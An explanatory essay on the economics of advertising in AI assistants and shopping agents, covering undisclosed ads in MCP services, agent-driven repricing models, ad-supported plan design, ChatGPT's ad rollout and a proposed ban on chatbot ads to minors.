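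Advertisers can also reach agents through the tools agents use. Many agents rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them call outside services such as a shop's product search. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues studied 101,363 open MCP services and found evidence of ads in 579 (0.57%). That is a minimum, because they couldn't examine services that require a login. They also identified 173 advertising networks that target agents, so the industry is preparing for a larger market than currently exists.

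The researchers collected 6,499 of these ads. Only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. On about half of the services that returned ads, the operator had inserted the ads itself, often as links that earn it a commission. Adding an intention to buy to a query changed many of the ads it returned, but not how much each tool disclosed. Even a proper label reaches only the agent, which may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag on every paid item, which the user's software would display whatever the agent wrote. An operator that hides its commissions today could also leave out the tags, so the software would need to check the tags against the links.

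### How sellers reprice when AI does the choosing

Even an agent that always picks the best available product for its user can leave buyers worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. Without AI, shoppers see only the two that a platform sells, and they give too much weight to whichever differs more between them, price or quality. In the model's solution, that is always price. The AI knows each shopper's tastes and can also find the third product. It either recommends the best two products or picks the best one itself. The platform earns a commission on the two products it carries, but this doesn't affect the AI's ranking.

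A shortlist can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose three lamps are worth $100, $80 and $40 to Ann, but she counts each dollar of quality as only 50 cents when she compares prices. The platform sells the best lamp for $47 and the worst for $18. The best lamp's extra $60 of quality feels like $30 to her, which is more than the $29 price difference, so she buys it and gains $53. An AI assistant then adds the middle lamp at $34, and competition lowers the best lamp's price to $45. The assistant lists these two lamps in the correct order, but the best lamp's extra $20 of quality feels like only $10 to Ann, less than the $11 price difference. She buys the middle lamp and gains only $46, although the best lamp is still on the list and is cheaper than before.

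Shoppers who fixate on price force sellers to keep prices low. An agent that chooses for such a shopper avoids her error by giving quality its full weight, but sellers know this, so it also removes the pressure on them to keep prices low. The agent also brings in a new competitor, which pushes prices down.

The model's formulas show how the balance can shift. Suppose the most eager buyer values the three products at $200, $120 and $100, other buyers value them proportionally less, and the platform sells the first two.

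| Weight that shoppers give quality without AI | Price of the best product without AI | Its price with an agent | Change in consumer surplus from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of its true value | $42.35 | $42.55 | +4% |
| 60% of its true value | $28.24 | $42.55 | −9% |

The agent makes the same choices at the same prices in both rows. It harms buyers in the second row because their bias had been keeping the best product cheap. An experiment that gives agents to a few shoppers would miss this effect, since sellers wouldn't change their prices for such a small group. Those shoppers would get better choices at the old prices, and the loss would appear only after most buyers had agents.

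The result depends on which products the platform sells. If the platform sells the best and worst products, an agent raises consumer surplus when the middle product, which it finds elsewhere, is good enough. The model also has only three sellers and no production costs, and it leaves out the time that agents save. If many sellers offered similar lamps, an agent that found the cheapest one would keep each seller from raising its price much.

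## Free AI services paid for by advertising

Ann uses an AI assistant every day and has never paid for it. The ads under its answers may annoy her or lead her to buy a bad lamp, but they may also be the reason she has the assistant. If removing the ads would make the assistant close, get worse or start charging, we have to weigh what it is worth to her against the harm the ads do.

### Ads as the price of a free service

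In *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (2005), Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate asked whether free television carries the right number of ads. Viewers find ads a nuisance, advertisers profit from them, and the broadcaster earns its revenue from advertisers. Each advertiser in the model sells a new product at the highest price a viewer would pay, so viewers gain nothing from what they buy. An ad is then good for society if the advertiser gains more from it than the nuisance costs viewers.

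Suppose a chatbot is worth 30 cents a day to Ann and costs 15 cents a day to provide. The best ad the company could show her is worth 10 cents to its advertiser, and the next four are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 cents. The company charges every advertiser the same price. It earns the most by charging 6 cents and showing three ads, because it could sell a fourth only by cutting the price of all four to 4 cents.

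If each ad annoys Ann by 1 cent, all five ads are worth showing, so the company shows too few. If each annoys her by 7 cents, only the best two are worth showing, so it shows too many. The company loses no money from her annoyance as long as she keeps using the chatbot. The table shows who gains each day when each ad annoys her by 7 cents.

| How the company pays for the chatbot | Ann | Advertisers | Company | Total surplus |
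|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ads, no fee | 9¢ | 6¢ | 3¢ | 18¢ |
| Two ads, no fee | 16¢ | 2¢ | 1¢ | 19¢ |
| One ad and a fee of 23¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 18¢ | 18¢ |
| No ads and a fee of 30¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 15¢ | 15¢ |
| No ads and no fee, so the chatbot closes | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |

Ann is better off with too many ads than with no chatbot. She also prefers the ads to a fee, although total surplus is 18 cents whether the chatbot is free with three ads or charges a fee and shows one. A company that can charge her takes her annoyance into account only because she will pay more for a chatbot that annoys her less. In practice a company can't set a separate fee for each person, so a fee also shuts out people who aren't willing to pay that much. Anderson and Coate found that letting broadcasters charge viewers can lower total surplus.

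Competition doesn't always help either. If Ann can switch to a similar chatbot with fewer ads, the company has a reason to cut its ads even when the ads hardly bother her and are worth a lot to advertisers. In Anderson and Coate's model, a monopoly can therefore create more total surplus than competing broadcasters.

The case for more ads depends on counting everything an advertiser gains as a gain to society. This ignores business stealing, in which an ad only takes a customer from a rival. Such an ad still helps pay for the chatbot, but so would an ad that helped someone discover a lamp they needed.

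### What ads cost Facebook users

The best evidence on how much people lose by seeing ads comes from an experiment at Facebook. Since 2013 the company has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users, starting the day they join. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compared this group with ordinary users in 13 countries.

In the spring of 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,166 people, including 13,449 in the group without ads. They asked each person whether they would stop using Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers carried out a small random share of the choices, and 113 people gave up Facebook and got paid.

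The median user with ads would have needed $31.04 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $31.95 for the median user without ads, so the ads seem to reduce the value of the service by 91 cents a month. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. The ads may therefore do no harm, and they are unlikely to reduce Facebook's value to the median user by more than about a tenth.

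This comparison is close to the test that Becker and Murphy proposed. It is better than asking people what they think of ads, because the survey never mentioned ads. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, possibly because the ads took them to other sites, but they valued it about as much, which shows that time is a poor measure of benefit.

If ads were the only way to keep Facebook free, the typical user would gain about ten times as much from the service as she could plausibly lose to the ads. But a Facebook without ads might charge a fee instead of closing. The $31 also partly reflects what a person would lose by being the only one to leave, since she would lose touch with friends who stayed.

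The measure misses some of the most important harms from ads. Someone who overlooked the cost of the bulbs when she bought a lamp through Facebook may blame the shop or never notice, so she values Facebook as much as before. Like other experiments that withhold ads from some people, this one can't detect effects on prices. It also covers only people who still use Facebook. If the ads drove away those who hated them most, the remaining users will seem to mind ads less than people in general do.

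Four of the seven authors were employees of Meta, which owns Facebook, and had a financial interest in the company. A fifth had worked there during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from it. Random assignment and real payments limit how much these ties could bias the result, but nobody can repeat the experiment without Meta's help.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that they didn't vary the number of ads or the amount of personal data used to target them. Other experiments they cite suggest that the kind of ad matters. On a search engine, people who saw more ads were more satisfied. On Pandora, a music service that interrupts songs with audio ads, people who got more ads listened less and were more likely to buy a subscription. The effect over 21 months was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

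### Who gains when an assistant adds ads

An AI company can change more than the number of ads. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a company that chooses the quality, ads and price of each of its plans together. Quality here includes a better model, more computing per answer or a higher limit on messages. A user's benefit from a plan is

U = θq(1 − δα) − T

where θ is how much the user values quality, q is the quality of the plan, α is its ad load (from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum), δ is the share of the quality that a full load of ads destroys, and T is the price. Ads can destroy quality by favouring a sponsor in the answer or by making users trust the assistant less or tell it less about themselves. In a survey that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% of 1,000 American users said that ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Better quality, on the other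 hand, raises the company's revenue from each ad, because an assistant that understands the user better can match ads better.

The company can't see how much each person values quality, so it has to keep the customers who value it most from switching to cheaper plans. Suppose Ann values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and a middle plan that costs $5 at $15. She would gain $10 from the middle plan, so the company can charge at most $20 for the ad-free one. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to her to $12 and its price falls to $4, she would gain only $8 from it, and the company can charge her $22 for the same ad-free plan.

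For the same reason, a company that lives on subscriptions alone gives nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least, because a good cheap plan would tempt the others to switch. Ad revenue can make it worth serving some of these people. With one of the paper's sets of figures, in which a full load of ads destroys 60% of a plan's quality, the formulas divide 100 users like this:

| Users, from least to most interested in quality | What they get when the company adds ads | Compared with subscriptions alone |
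|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | No useful service | No change |
| 26–50 | Useful service with a full load of ads | Better off, because they had none before |
| 51–67 | Higher quality with a full load of ads | Better off |
| 68–85 | Lower quality with some ads | Worse off |
| 86–100 | The same ad-free service at a price 5% to 8% higher | Worse off |

More people gain than lose, but the losses are larger, so consumer surplus falls by about 17%. The company's profit rises by more than consumers lose. Ji and colleagues prove that the sum of consumer surplus and profit always rises under their main assumptions, even when consumers as a group are worse off.

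### A ban, a cap or no limit

Ji and colleagues then model a regulator's limit on the ad load. In their main example, a full load of ads destroys 90% of quality. A cap at 78% of the full load gives consumers 18% more surplus than a complete ban and 55% more than no limit. The cap leaves enough ad revenue to pay for service to people who would otherwise get none. It also makes the cheaper plans more useful, so the company has to offer its best customers a better deal to keep them from switching to those plans.

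A stricter cap on ads can be worse for consumers than a ban. As the limit tightens, the company loses its reason to serve people at the bottom, while those in the middle still put up with some ads. The gains for the middle and top outweigh the service lost at the bottom only when the cap is close to a complete ban.

This result depends heavily on the 90% figure. With the 60% figures used for the table, a slightly tighter limit would lower consumer surplus, although a complete ban would raise it. A slight limit would also hurt consumers in this model if ads reduced an assistant's value as little as they reduce Facebook's, which is by at most about a tenth. The argument for a moderate cap is therefore strongest where ads badly damage the answers, and weak where they sit in a separate box that users can ignore.

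The result also assumes a monopoly. If a rival offered a similar ad-free plan, the company couldn't raise the price of its own just by making its cheaper plans worse. The users in the model also differ only in how much they value quality, so two users who value quality equally can't differ in how much they dislike ads.

The model's most questionable assumption is that each unit of advertising reduces quality by a fixed share. A limit on the number of ads would not stop a company from making each ad harder to ignore, or from earning commissions by steering users within its answers. Another limitation is that ads in the model can reduce an assistant's value to a user but can never leave her worse off than if she hadn't used it. In reality, someone who takes a payday loan on an assistant's advice may lose far more than the assistant was worth to her.

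### Ads now or subscribers later

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) study a similar company over time in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*. The company keeps its plans fixed and decides, each time a non-subscriber asks a question, whether to show an ad with the answer. An ad earns money immediately, but repeated ads make the user more likely to leave for good, while good answers without ads make her more likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

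The company's best policy is to show an ad only if it earns more now than the company expects to lose later. If a user is worth $30 in future business and an ad raises the chance that she leaves by a tenth of a percentage point, the ad's expected cost is 3 cents, so the company should show it if it earns 5 cents. If the presence of a rival assistant doubles the ad's effect on her chance of leaving, the expected cost rises to 6 cents and the company should not show the ad.

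In the simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. Switching to ad-free answers later didn't make up for the loss. These results follow partly from the model's assumptions that ads drive users away and that those who leave never come back.

| | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the company chooses | Quality, ads and price of every plan | Whether to show an ad with each answer |
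| What holds ads back | They make plans worth less to users who value quality | Users leave or never subscribe |
| Rivals | None in the main model | They push the company toward fewer ads |
| Measures what users gain or lose | Yes | No |

Competition could therefore protect users from some of the losses in Ji and colleagues' model if they notice the ads and can easily switch services. But a new rival can also lead every service to show more ads, as Anderson and Peitz found. And Zhang and colleagues' rule protects users only from ads that annoy them, because a user who is happy with a recommendation has no reason to leave, even if it cost her money.

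### ChatGPT's plans and revenue

OpenAI offers a menu of plans much like the one in Ji and colleagues' model. The Go plan, which carries ads like the free one, cost $8 a month in the United States at launch, according to PitchOnNet's *ChatGPT rolls out ad testing for US Free and Go plan users*. The ad-free Plus and Pro plans cost more. Free users can also turn off ads if they accept fewer daily messages and lose some tools, such as image generation, according to OpenAI's help page. The share of free users who choose this option would be a useful measure of how much users mind the ads.

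The menu doesn't show whether the rest of the model is right. To test it, researchers would need to know how good the middle plans would have been without ads, and whether ads let OpenAI charge more for Plus. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that ads had no impact on its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. Someone who ignores an ad doesn't dismiss it either, so a low dismissal rate doesn't show that people find the ads useful.

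OpenAI says ads help pay for free access, but so far they can have covered only a small part of its cost. By the end of August 2026, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The rate reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, warned that the $3 billion figure was extrapolated from a single peak day of sales, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026).

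The $2 billion is about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. It comes to less than $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, though many of them never see ads. OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

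ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it carried any ads, so investors and paying customers must have covered the cost. They may not do so forever, and the quality of the free plan could then depend on ad revenue. But for now, it would be wrong to credit ads with everything free users get from ChatGPT.

Zhang and colleagues' rule also implies that a company will show more ads today if it gives less weight to next year's subscribers. OpenAI reportedly wants its employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

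### Which conversations can carry ads

OpenAI has changed its rules about which topics ads can appear near as the business has grown. When the tests began in February 2026, the company said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". By October, its help page excluded "personal health" instead of health in general, which could allow ads next to less personal questions about health.

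OpenAI has also changed which advertisers it allows. Its *Ad policies* at first limited ads mainly to subjects such as household goods, travel and education, and allowed financial, legal and healthcare advertisers only with the company's approval. By August, the eligible health categories included health insurance, dental services, medical testing and supplements, according to Search Engine Journal. Legal advertisers could promote only general legal education, and political ads remained banned.

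Supplements are the most troubling item on the list, because neither repeat sales nor users' satisfaction with ChatGPT would show that a pill doesn't work. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of its answers prevents some kinds of steering, but the advertiser's own claims can still be false.

### Keeping ads away from children

In March 2026, US Senator Edward Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. He also questioned seven large AI companies about their safeguards. The bill was still a proposal when Ji and colleagues described it in October 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

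A ban on ads for minors could cause the harm that Ji and colleagues describe, because few children can buy a subscription. Without ads, a company earns almost nothing from them and has less reason to give them a good service. But OpenAI already serves teenagers without showing them ads, perhaps because it hopes they will become paying customers. A ban may also benefit children more than adults, since Bernheim and Rangel's case for overruling people's choices applies to the very young, though less strongly to a 17-year-old.

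For ChatGPT, the ban would partly turn a company rule into law. OpenAI tries to keep ads off minors' accounts by using the age people give and a prediction based on signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. The prediction will miss some teenagers. People can also see ads without logging in, so a child could see them, though OpenAI says these ads are suitable for all audiences. A law would have to specify how sure a company must be of someone's age before it shows an ad. A strict standard would protect more children, but it could require adults to prove their age before using a free assistant that carries ads.
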